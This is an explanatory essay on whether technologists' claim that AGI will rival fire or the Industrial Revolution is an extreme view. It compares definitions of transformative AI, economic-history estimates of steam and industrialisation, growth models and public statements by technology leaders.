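# Is It an Extreme View Among Technologists That AGI Will Matter as Much as Fire or the Industrial Revolution?

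## What the claim says and what would make it extreme

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Several of the largest technology companies are trying to build it, and their leaders often make the very large claim that it will change human life as much as fire, the steam engine or the Industrial Revolution did. People mastered fire long before anyone kept records. The Industrial Revolution was the shift to coal power and factory production that began in Britain in the middle of the eighteenth century, and most economic historians date modern economic growth from it.

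The claim is that AGI will matter as much as fire or the Industrial Revolution. How many technologists believe it is a separate question from whether it is true. Counting the people who believe it requires a claim with a fixed meaning, which most public statements lack. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has called AI "more profound than fire or electricity", and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, ask what that could mean. The two comparisons imply quite different amounts of change.

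### AGI and transformative AI

Definitions of AGI describe what a machine can do. The loosest ones cover any intellectual task a human can perform, without specifying which human or at what price, so surveys require a more precise definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a two-part test, which the institute put to its standing panel of experts. First, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Second, running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

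Transformative AI is a term for what a machine does to the world. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used it: AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a longer version, under which AI counts as transformative if it meets any one of these conditions:

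- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or earned more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky conceded that neither version strictly implies the other.

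A system could qualify as AGI or as transformative AI without qualifying as both. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments. It might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did while lacking most other human abilities. A system that costs five times a worker's wage, by contrast, could pass the institute's test for AGI but fail Karnofsky's condition about jobs solely because of its price. He did expect that anything deserving the name AGI would probably be transformative, but that is a forecast, and someone can accept that AGI is coming and still doubt it. "Transformative AI will transform society" is true by definition, so we learn nothing when a technologist agrees with it.

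Some economists set a numerical threshold. According to the former IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, counts AI as transformative if it raises growth in total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labour and capital cannot explain. If the historical average were 1% a year, the threshold would be 3% to 5%. The great advantage of this threshold is that statisticians could check it, but it would miss changes that have little effect on output, such as the invention of nuclear weapons.

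Readers tend to take the comparison as a weaker claim than its users intend. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the organisation's definition misunderstood it. He partly blamed the phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history. Neither the Black Death nor the two world wars changed them nearly as much as the original Industrial Revolution did. Such misunderstanding matters for any poll on the subject, because an executive who ticks "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" while thinking of smart factories is agreeing to a much weaker claim than the one stated.

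### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to classify transformative technologies by the size of their effects. In their account, all such technologies cause practically irreversible change, meaning that no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. They then define three levels based on how broad and how extreme the effects are.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels of transformative AI. Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI, with no modifier, would change most important parts of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI would do that and also change the long-run course of measures of human progress, such as income and health. The only precedents they give for this level are the agricultural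 and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky uses "transformative" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative", so two people can use the same word and mean different levels.

The steam engine is hard to place in this scheme. Like electricity, it is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that scholars disagree about how much of the Industrial Revolution to credit to steam, and that no single invention has clearly produced change on that scale alone. Clusters of inventions, together with other changes in society, seem to have produced it. "As big as the steam engine" may therefore be a smaller claim than "as big as the Industrial Revolution", although people use the two interchangeably. But they add that AI may be less a single technology than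 a method that yields a cluster of them, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning.

Fire doesn't fit into the scheme. Muehlhauser left even the agricultural revolution off his charts because most of it happened before recorded history, and fire is far older than farming, so nobody can chart its effect on productivity. Comparing AGI to fire conveys a sense of magnitude but very little that anyone could measure.

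### The Technological Richter Scale

The statistician Nate Silver proposed a ranking that does include fire. His book *On the Edge* adapts the earthquake scale to rank inventions on ten levels by their effect on society. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Silver's description of each level in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. The bottom of the scale covers half-formed ideas and unsold prototypes. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) used levels 5 to 10 to ask the Forecasting Research Institute's panel how large AI's effect would be by 2040, but shortened Silver's descriptions and changed some of his examples.

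| Level | Panel's label | Silver's examples | Panel's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | Cool Ranch Doritos, a leading brand of windshield wipers | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | Post-it notes, the VCR | The VCR |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet | Electricity, cars |
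| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | AI taking humanity's dominant position on Earth | The rise of humans |

Silver's scale is logarithmic. Each level represents ten times the effect of the one below, and inventions at that level appear about a tenth as often. The panel's labels also rise by factors of ten, from decade to century to millennium. By this measure, "as big as electricity" and "as big as fire" differ by a whole level, nominally a factor of ten, but Pichai groups them together.

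The tenfold factor is only nominal. Silver uses decimals, with Post-it notes at 6.0 and the VCR near the top of the 6s, so each level is a band. A level 8 technology and a level 9 technology can therefore differ by a factor of about 1.3 (8.9 and 9.0) or about 80 (8.0 and 9.9). "Effect on society" also has no unit that anyone could use to verify the tenfold steps. Murphy and colleagues described their question as "inherently subjective" and said they would never score the answers against an outcome.

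People can also disagree about where a particular technology belongs. Silver puts nuclear weapons at 9 because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat them as the model of the lowest kind of transformation because their effects stayed within a few domains. Silver was judging the worst that could happen, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone were judging how broad the actual effects were. Someone who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe and someone who expects it to remake every workplace may therefore both answer "level 9" while imagining very different futures.

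Mowshowitz raises a different objection. He doubts that AI could stop at level 9, because he thinks a system powerful enough to rival fire would soon lead to machines smarter than people, which is a 10. He calls the sceptical scenario, in which progress stalls, "only internet big", and that is still an 8. In his view, the serious disagreement is over whether AI will be an 8 or a 10, and the comparison with fire falls between the two.

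### Four things a speaker can leave open

The most obvious ambiguity in the usual claim is which past event the speaker has in mind. The speaker can also leave it unclear whether they are assuming AGI will be built or predicting it, when they expect the change to come, and how likely they think it is.

At a September 2025 meeting at Stanford on transformative AI, the organisers told economists to suspend disbelief. According to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, each author was to assume that the technology exists, in a form such as millions of systems working at the level of the world's brightest minds, and then think through what follows. An economist who concluded under those rules that wages would collapse had made a conditional forecast, about what would happen if such AI existed. That forecast doesn't show whether the economist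 expects AGI this decade, or ever.

Other statements predict both the technology and its effects. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that superhuman AI will have an impact over the next decade "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The sentence gives an event and a time frame but no probability, so a reader will naturally take it as close to certain.

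Ten years ago, Karnofsky made a version of the claim that was specific on all four points. He compared the technology's effect to that of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, predicted its arrival instead of assuming it, set a limit of 20 years, and put the chance at 10% or more. He was moderately confident in that figure and highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. The 20-year limit could still apply either to the technology's arrival or to its effects. Muehlhauser explained that the organisation did not necessarily expect the full effect within the period, only a decent chance that it would be more or less locked in by then.

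A forecast date can also depend on the assumption that AGI will arrive. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they did, when that would happen. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, because 2050 is the midpoint only of the cases in which AGI arrives. Summarizing this as "experts expect AGI by 2050" makes it sound more likely than not.

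Take, then, the ordinary sentence "AGI will be as big as the Industrial Revolution". It could stand for any of these:

- If anyone ever builds AGI, its effects will probably come to equal those of electricity.
- If anyone ever builds AGI, its effects will probably come to equal those of the Industrial Revolution.
- There is at least a 10% chance that AI will have changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did by 2040.
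- There is at least a 90% chance that AI will have changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did by 2040.

The electricity version is the weakest, though someone with a loose sense of history may mean no more than that. The 90% version is by far the strongest. The other two can't be ranked by strength. An engineer who thinks AGI is two centuries away can accept the conditional claim about the Industrial Revolution and reject every version with a 2040 date. Another may think AGI is impossible and still allow a 10% chance by 2040, because narrower systems might have an effect that large. Surveying the same thousand people could produce four different levels of agreement, depending on which version they were shown.

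### Three meanings of "extreme"

People who call a view extreme may mean that few members of some group hold it, that it is far from the middle of the group's opinions, or that it claims something enormous, no matter who agrees. Only the first two meanings depend on the group, and whether a view is extreme in either of those senses can change when the group does.

A claim can be strong in content without being rare. Nearly every physicist accepts that clocks run more slowly at sea level than on a mountain. The expectation about AGI could be in the same position among technologists. If most of them hold it, it is an ordinary opinion in that group, though still a sweeping one. A mild claim can also be rare. If someone told a panel of experts that AI will matter about as much as windshield wipers, few of them would probably agree.

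A view can also be far from the median without being rare. Murphy and colleagues asked a panel of experts what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs that AI had helped discover. The top quarter of the panel expected more than half, and the bottom quarter expected less than a tenth. Each of these views is far from the median but shared by a quarter of the panel, and in a group this divided, opinions near the median may be the rare ones.

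How rare the view is also depends on how probable someone must think the outcome is to count as holding it. In the institute's 2026 survey, the average expert gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, with level 8 still the most likely single outcome. Someone who answers that way does not expect AI to rival fire or the Industrial Revolution if "expect" means more likely than not, but does hold the view if a one-in-ten chance is enough. Karnofsky likewise gave a modest probability to a strong claim, and Muehlhauser still described his position as "very contentious". Calling such a view an outlier, a position far from the centre of a group's opinions, requires a threshold, which means little unless the researcher sets it before seeing the answers.

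### Who counts as a technologist

In the broad sense, a technologist is anyone whose job is to research, build, run or fund technology. This includes staff at the leading AI companies, as well as hospital database administrators, chip plant engineers and investors in medical devices. AI researchers are one part of this group, and the executives quoted in newspapers are a tiny part.

How extreme a view seems depends on the group it is compared with. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue that society will absorb AI gradually, as it absorbed electricity and other general-purpose technologies. This view is at level 8 on Silver's scale, yet many readers took them for sceptics. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they replied that the view could count as sceptical "only in the Silicon Valley bubble", and that their expectations about labour seemed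 to be towards the aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject.

The evidence is mixed. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences, rarely statistically significant, between their experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. But they had recruited people whom policymakers would be inclined to consult about AI, which leaves out most people who work in technology. Industry experts also responded less often than the others, making up 36% of the invitation list but 20% of respondents. The researchers corrected for this by weighting the four categories equally. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that people who take part in surveys about advanced AI may be unusually enthusiastic about it. He also acknowledged that the technical advisers he relied on most, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, were close friends and not a representative sample.

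How common this view appears can depend heavily on which group is counted. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 10,000 technologists include 200 at leading AI companies, and that 70% of those 200 expect AGI to rival the Industrial Revolution, compared with 15% of the other 9,800. Most technologists at the AI companies would then hold the view, but only 1,610 people, or about one in six, would hold it across the whole profession. Of those 1,610, 1,470 would work elsewhere, so a reporter who looked only at the AI companies would miss about nine in ten of the people who hold the view.

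## How large the steam engine and the Industrial Revolution were

The claim that AGI will be as big as the Industrial Revolution is only as precise as historians' knowledge of how big the Industrial Revolution was. They usually measure its size by growth in output per person, which is everything a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. This measure leaves out health, freedom and how income is distributed. It is useful because historians have reconstructed it for England year by year back to 1270, so they can compare growth before, during and after industrialisation.

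### Slow growth that lasted

The growth rates below come from the economic historian Stephen Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*.

| Period | Output per person, % a year | Population, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1270s–1700 (England) | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 1700–1750s (Great Britain) | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| 1800s–1850s | 0.74 | 1.34 |
| 1870–1913 (United Kingdom) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
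| 1950–1973 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 2007–2018 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the first half of the nineteenth century, as factories spread, British output per person grew by only about 0.75 per cent a year. This was slightly slower than in the decades after the Black Death, when so many people had died that the survivors had more land and equipment each. Income and population now rose together, which was new. Slumps also became fewer and milder, and Broadberry thinks this mattered more than faster growth in the good years.

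Historians have lowered their estimates of productivity growth during the Industrial Revolution since the early 1980s. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, cites estimates from that time that show total factor productivity growth rising from 0.2% a year before 1800 to 1.3% between 1800 and 1830. Crafts prefers later estimates of 0.3% a year for 1780–1831 and 0.75% for 1831–1873.

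When Britain's growth began to speed up is still disputed. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted a series of straight trend lines to the same output data that Broadberry uses. They put trend growth in output per person at 0.03% a year before 1663, 0.84% from 1663 to 1707, 0.27% from 1707 to 1822, and 1.03% from 1822 to 1913. They chose the break dates by eye, so the exact years deserve little weight, but on these figures Britain's growth sped up twice, the first time a century before the factories.

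Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, reached a similar view from wages and population. When a farming population grows on a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less output, and wages fall. England's population and real wages were almost the same in 1630 as in 1300, so productivity could hardly have risen in between. Both then began to rise together, which is possible only if productivity is growing. They estimate productivity growth at zero before 1600, about 0.2% a year from 1600 to 1800, and about 0.5% a year from 1810 to 1860. Gregory Clark, using incomes instead of output, found that people at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no richer than their ancestors four centuries earlier.

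The large changes came from compounding. At Broadberry's rates, output per person rose about 2.3-fold between 1700 and 1870 and nearly sevenfold between 1870 and 2018, or about 15-fold overall. Great Britain's population grew from about 6 million in 1700 to about 26 million in 1870. Elsewhere, most of the change came later. World life expectancy rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2025).

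Many of the people who lived through industrialisation gained little from it. According to Broadberry, about a fifth of the English population was still living at bare subsistence in the nineteenth century. The Economics Observatory dates the rise in average real wages to around the 1860s, but in the series Bouscasse and colleagues use, building labourers' wages began rising sharply soon after 1800.

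### Steam on its own

To find out how much of this growth to credit to steam, Crafts used growth accounting. The method starts from the growth of output and subtracts whatever came from using more capital and more labour. Each input's growth counts in proportion to its share of national income:

growth of output = (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + growth of total factor productivity

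From 1831 to 1873, for example, British output grew by 2.4% a year. Capital grew by about 2.25% a year and had a share of 0.4, so it contributed 0.9 percentage points. Labour grew by about 1.25% a year and had a share of 0.6, so it contributed another 0.75. The remaining 0.75 is total factor productivity growth, which includes better technology, better organisation and any errors in the other figures.

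Crafts then estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker, both by giving each worker more power and by making power cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, the steam horsepower of stationary engines grew by 3.9% a year per worker. These engines accounted for about 2.2% of national income, so the extra engines added 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. Over the same period, the annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Multiplying that saving by the 9.7 million horsepower in use gives nearly £38 million, or 1.84% of national output, which is about 0.05 points a year when spread over forty years. The two effects together come to 0.14 points a year. Crafts did the same calculation for the railways and added the results.

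| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

*Percentage points added to yearly growth in British output per worker.*

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. For the next sixty years, steam added at most two hundredths of a percentage point to annual growth. Crafts estimated a delay of about 80 years before its major impact. The published version of the paper, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), dates the peak to about a hundred years after the invention.

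The delay was mostly due to cost. Water wheels stayed cheap, and steam didn't supply as much power as they did until 1830, when engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Early engines also burned a great deal of coal. Before Watt, engines needed 30 pounds of coal to do work that his engine did with 12.5. The high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5 pounds for the same work, and engines of the early twentieth century needed 2. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

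By this method, steam also contributed less to productivity growth than computers did. Crafts compared his figures with an estimate that information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. Nearly 0.2 points of that come from statisticians adjusting computer prices for quality more generously than anyone can adjust steam engine prices. Even without those points, the estimate exceeds steam's contribution in its best two decades.

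These numbers probably understate steam's importance. Crafts acknowledged that he was measuring steam's share of the growth that happened, not how much slower growth would have been without it. He also left out spillovers, the gains that steam made possible in other industries. He thought these were negligible before 1850 but perhaps important afterwards, when better engines helped factories to grow and steamships cut the cost of trade. His calculation also omits steam's effect on the need for land. Before steam, producing energy required land to grow wood and animal feed. Coal-fired engines loosened that limit, and Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the rise in output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land.

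Nearly twenty years later, Crafts (2021) argued in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention" rather than fast productivity growth at the time. This is the reading of history most favourable to large claims about AGI, because a machine that does research would also be a new method of invention. It also makes such claims much harder to check, since growth statistics could look ordinary for decades whether or not the claims were true.

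### Electricity in the factory

Electricity followed a similar course. The economic historian Paul David studied American factories to explain why computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity figures. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Engineers built these factories several storeys high and placed each machine according to the power it needed. Early adopters of electricity often just replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

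The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then build on one storey, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings and managers who knew how to use them, and few owners would scrap a working factory to make the change. Crafts summarises David's finding that electricity gave American growth its major boost about 40 years after the first commercial generating stations opened.

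The delay was therefore about half as long as steam's, and Crafts thought information technology had taken effect faster than either. Two or three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show that "as big as steam" is a very different forecast from "as big as steam within ten years", because steam itself took longer than that to have its effect.

### Why nobody can measure fire

Archaeologists cannot date the first controlled use of fire to within several hundred thousand years. Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa has traces of burning from about a million years ago, but signs of regular use become common only around 400,000 years ago. Economists have almost no data from that period. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) assembled one of the longest series of world output ever attempted, but the series before 10,000 BC rests on two population estimates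 of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million people in 750,000 BC.

Researchers credit fire mostly with biological and social effects. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking let our ancestors get more energy from the same food, which allowed them to evolve smaller guts and larger brains. Sceptics reply that brains had already grown a great deal before hearths became common. Fire's other effects are less disputed. It kept people warm in cold regions, kept predators away and gave people light to talk by after dark, and much later it made pottery and metalworking possible.

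If Wrangham is right, fire changed the species that used it, which output per person can't measure. Hanson estimates that the hunter-gatherer economy doubled about every 224,000 years, or grew 0.0003% a year. If fire had made growth ten times faster, the increase would still have been less than 0.003 percentage points a year.

### Four yardsticks

Someone comparing AGI with the Industrial Revolution could have any of these quantities in mind:

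- the rise in the growth rate, in percentage points
- the ratio of the new growth rate to the old one
- the level of income that people eventually reach
- the change in how people live, including how long they live and what work they do

These can rank the same events quite differently. The table compares three periods of faster growth in Britain, using Crafts and Mills's trends for the two earlier periods and Broadberry's averages for the post-war boom.

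| | 1663–1707 | 1822–1913 | 1950–1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per person before | 0.03% | 0.27% | 1.4% |
| Growth per person during | 0.84% | 1.03% | 2.4% |
| Rise, in percentage points | 0.81 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| Ratio of new growth to old | 28 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Income at the end ÷ income at the start | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Of the three periods, the post-war boom had the largest rise in the growth rate in percentage points, and industrialisation had the smallest. The largest rise by ratio came during the reign of Charles II and its aftermath, a period nobody cites as a precedent for AGI. Industrialisation ranks first only by how much income rose, because it lasted longer. Its lead would be much larger if the count ran to the present, but the count would then include the post-war boom.

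The ratio is also sensitive to error in the earlier growth rate. Crafts and Mills's margin of error for growth before 1663 runs from 0.00% to 0.06%. At 0.06%, the ratio falls from 28 to 14, and as the earlier rate approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit.

How people live is harder to quantify, but industrialisation clearly changed it more than the post-war boom did. The share of British workers in agriculture fell from 37% in 1759 to 22% in 1871 and 12% in 1911. During the post-war boom, it fell from 5% to 3%.

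Whether the Industrial Revolution counts as transformative can depend on the baseline. The economists' definition of transformative AI requires total factor productivity to grow at three to five times its historical average. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth rose from 0.2% a year to 0.5%, a factor of 2.5, which is too small to qualify. But if the historical average goes back to 1250 and includes the centuries of no growth, it falls to about 0.07%, and the factor rises to about seven, well above the threshold.

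The same ambiguity affects forecasts, because two technologists can correctly say they expect another Industrial Revolution while predicting very different growth rates. Suppose a rich country's output per person is growing at 2% a year. If AGI adds as many percentage points as industrialisation did, growth rises to about 2.8%, which many people would barely notice from one year to the next. If AGI multiplies growth by the same factor as industrialisation did, growth rises to 7.6%.

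An economy growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years. At 2.5% it takes 28 years, and at 3.5% about 20. At 30%, the rate at which some forecasters start to call growth "explosive", it takes about two years and eight months. After 20 years of 30% growth, an economy would be 190 times its original size, compared with twice its original size at 3.5%. Industrialisation shortened the doubling time of British output per person from about 257 years to 68.

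### Muehlhauser's long view

The best-known argument that the Industrial Revolution was enormous is based on the levels of measures such as income, and on how people lived. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* gives the details behind his six charts, which run from 1000 BC to AD 2000. They cover life expectancy, income per person, the share of people above extreme poverty, energy use, the power to make war, and the share of people living in democracies. All six are nearly flat for most of that time and then rise steeply after 1800.

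Average world life expectancy may have varied by about 5 years over the almost three thousand years before industrialisation, and it then rose by about 36. World income per person had stayed between roughly $90 and $200, in 1990 prices, and by 2000 it was $6,539. To show how hard it would be for a new technology to match these changes, Muehlhauser noted that a complete cure for cancer would add less than three years to American life expectancy.

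Some of the flatness comes from missing data. For life expectancy and poverty before 1800, Muehlhauser drew a gently rising line to represent what historians generally believe. His source on democracy begins in 1800, so he set every earlier year to zero. The figures for energy and war cover only the most developed regions of East and West, and he found no usable long-run data on happiness or social ties, which many people would consider central to well-being. The rise since 1800 is not in doubt because of these gaps, but we can't learn much from the charts about earlier periods.

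The scale of the charts matters too, because on a linear axis anything that grows at a steady percentage for long enough looks flat and then suddenly steep. In *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?*, Freitas-Groff (2017) readily accepted that living conditions changed enormously, but one can accept that without accepting that there was a sharp turn.

A bigger problem is deciding what caused the rise in life expectancy. Muehlhauser assumed for convenience that the Industrial Revolution did, and said that this was "quite plausibly wrong". He dates the Industrial Revolution to about 1760 to 1830, but world life expectancy in 1900 was still at most a few years above the pre-industrial range. Nearly all of the gain therefore came in the twentieth century, along with antibiotics, vaccines and clean water. If those count as part of the Industrial Revolution, then saying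 that AGI will be as big compares one technology with two centuries of inventions. A technologist may well mean that, but it is a far larger claim than saying that AGI will matter as much as what happened by 1830.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson, an economist, looked much further back and asked whether such a transition could happen again. He modeled world output as a sequence of modes, each with a constant growth rate. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years once industry has fully taken over. Each new mode grows more than a hundred times faster than the one before.

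Hanson modeled the changeover by combining the output of the old mode, *x*, and the new mode, *y*, as (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, this is a simple sum. A high value of *a* means that the new mode displaces the old one abruptly, and a value near zero means that the two work together and the change is gradual. The best-fitting value was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land, and only 0.094 for industry.

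Hanson then supposed that the next mode of growth would outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes had outpaced their predecessors. World output would then double about every one to two weeks. In another version of the paper, he wrote of a doubling time in days. He found these numbers fantastic, but noted that a similar forecast made before farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic. If he is right, comparing AGI to the Industrial Revolution may understate its effects.

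The evidence for this is thin. There have been only two transitions between human growth modes, and Hanson got a third by counting the growth of animal brains before humans existed. His dates for the next transition vary widely with the method. Two of them, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he revised the paper, while others were 2067, 2075 and 2120. He also tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1900. It predicted that world output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but output grew 37-fold, and he concluded that the model was less reliable about timing than about growth rates.

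Economic history may not divide into separate growth modes. Karnofsky observes in *A note on historical economic growth* that the same history could reflect one continuous acceleration, in which a larger economy produces more ideas and so grows faster. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) includes a plot of the doubling time of world output against the size of that output, and the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend. AI Impacts called this analysis very crude and took no considered view. But if the pattern is real, the Industrial Revolution was not a jump, and we can infer little from its size about how large the next transition would be.

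Hanson's model also overestimated recent growth. In the model, industry's contribution overtakes that of the older economy in 2020, which implies that world output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year around then. It grew by 3% to 4% a year in the decade before the pandemic.

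## What technology leaders and their critics say in public

Technology leaders have compared AI to earlier inventions for about ten years, and the comparisons have become more ambitious. In 2017 the popular one was electricity. By 2025 the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described AI as ten times the Industrial Revolution. The rest of what these people said often makes the claim smaller or vaguer, but headlines usually leave it out.

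### From electricity to ten Industrial Revolutions

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, helped make the electricity comparison famous. "AI is the new electricity," he said in a talk featured in insideHPC's *Andrew Ng on why Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017). He meant software much like what already existed, and he had trouble thinking of an industry it wouldn't transform in the next several years. But in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Andrew Ng* (2017), he also called AI "extremely limited" compared with human intelligence and saw no clear path to sentient machines. Someone can therefore rank AI with electricity without expecting AGI soon.

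Sundar Pichai compared AI with fire and electricity at Davos in January 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google*. At a Google town hall that year he called it "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire". He repeated the comparison at Davos in 2020, in an interview carried by TechCentral. In 2023 he told *60 Minutes* that AI was more profound than fire, electricity "or anything that we've done in the past". Prakash (2023) noted in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'* that he had been saying this for five years.

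Pichai did not mention AGI or give a date more exact than "one day" in any of these remarks. He also used fire as an example of something dangerous that people had learned to control. "It kills people, too," he said in 2018. That comparison would hold even for a technology much less important than fire.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, predicted in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that technological progress over the next hundred years would be "far larger than all we've made since we first controlled fire". The prediction covers all technology, and by one measure ordinary growth would make it true. If income per person grew by 2% a year, it would reach about 7.2 times today's level after a century. The gain would be 6.2 times today's income, while everything people have gained since they mastered fire can't add up to more than today's income. Any steady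 growth above about 0.7% a year would be enough. Altman called AI itself a fourth great revolution after the agricultural, the industrial and the computational, which puts computers in the same class as farming.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, makes the strongest version of the claim. In August 2025 he told *The Guardian* that the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster", as Crouse (2025) reported. In a 2026 conversation at Stanford, published by McDowell (2026), he dropped the "maybe". He predicted AGI around 2030, give or take a year, and expected its effects to unfold over a decade instead of a century. He multiplied the two tens to get "a hundred X", which he thought was probably an underestimate.

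"Ten times the Industrial Revolution" can mean at least two things. British output per person rose about 2.5-fold between 1822 and 1913, a gain of 150%. Ten times that gain is 1,500%, which would take growth of about 32% a year to achieve in a decade. The Decoder's headline, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, suggests ten in a row, which over a decade would multiply income by 2.5 every year. Hassabis may not have had income in mind, and he says only that he "sometimes" quantifies AGI this way.

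Other leaders are less specific. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in May 2024 that "the next industrial revolution has begun", referring to the data centres that companies and governments were already building with Nvidia's chips. According to OpenAI's summary of a February 2026 event, Josh Achiam, the company's chief futurist, compared AI to the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions and said it was moving faster. His comparison covers more than one level of Silver's scale, which puts the internet a level below agriculture.

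Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has recently emphasised speed more than any historical parallel. In a January 2026 essay he warned that AI would "test who we are as a species", as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. In May he said AI was moving faster than all previous technologies, according to Fortune (2026). In an interview summarised in TeamDay's *Dario Amodei*, he said models were close to human-level intelligence and compared society to people watching a tsunami approach and explaining it away.

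### Leaders and critics who play it down

In Patel's *Satya Nadella*, a podcast interview from February 2025, the Microsoft chief executive said that if AI is like the Industrial Revolution, "let's have that Industrial Revolution type of growth". Nadella dismissed companies' self-awarded AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%.

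Nadella was criticising hype, but his standard of 10% annual growth amounts to roughly one Industrial Revolution per decade. British output grew by only about 2.4% a year between 1831 and 1873, so the Industrial Revolution did not meet that standard. If the world economy grew at 10%, output per person would rise almost as much in ten years as it did in Britain between 1822 and 1913.

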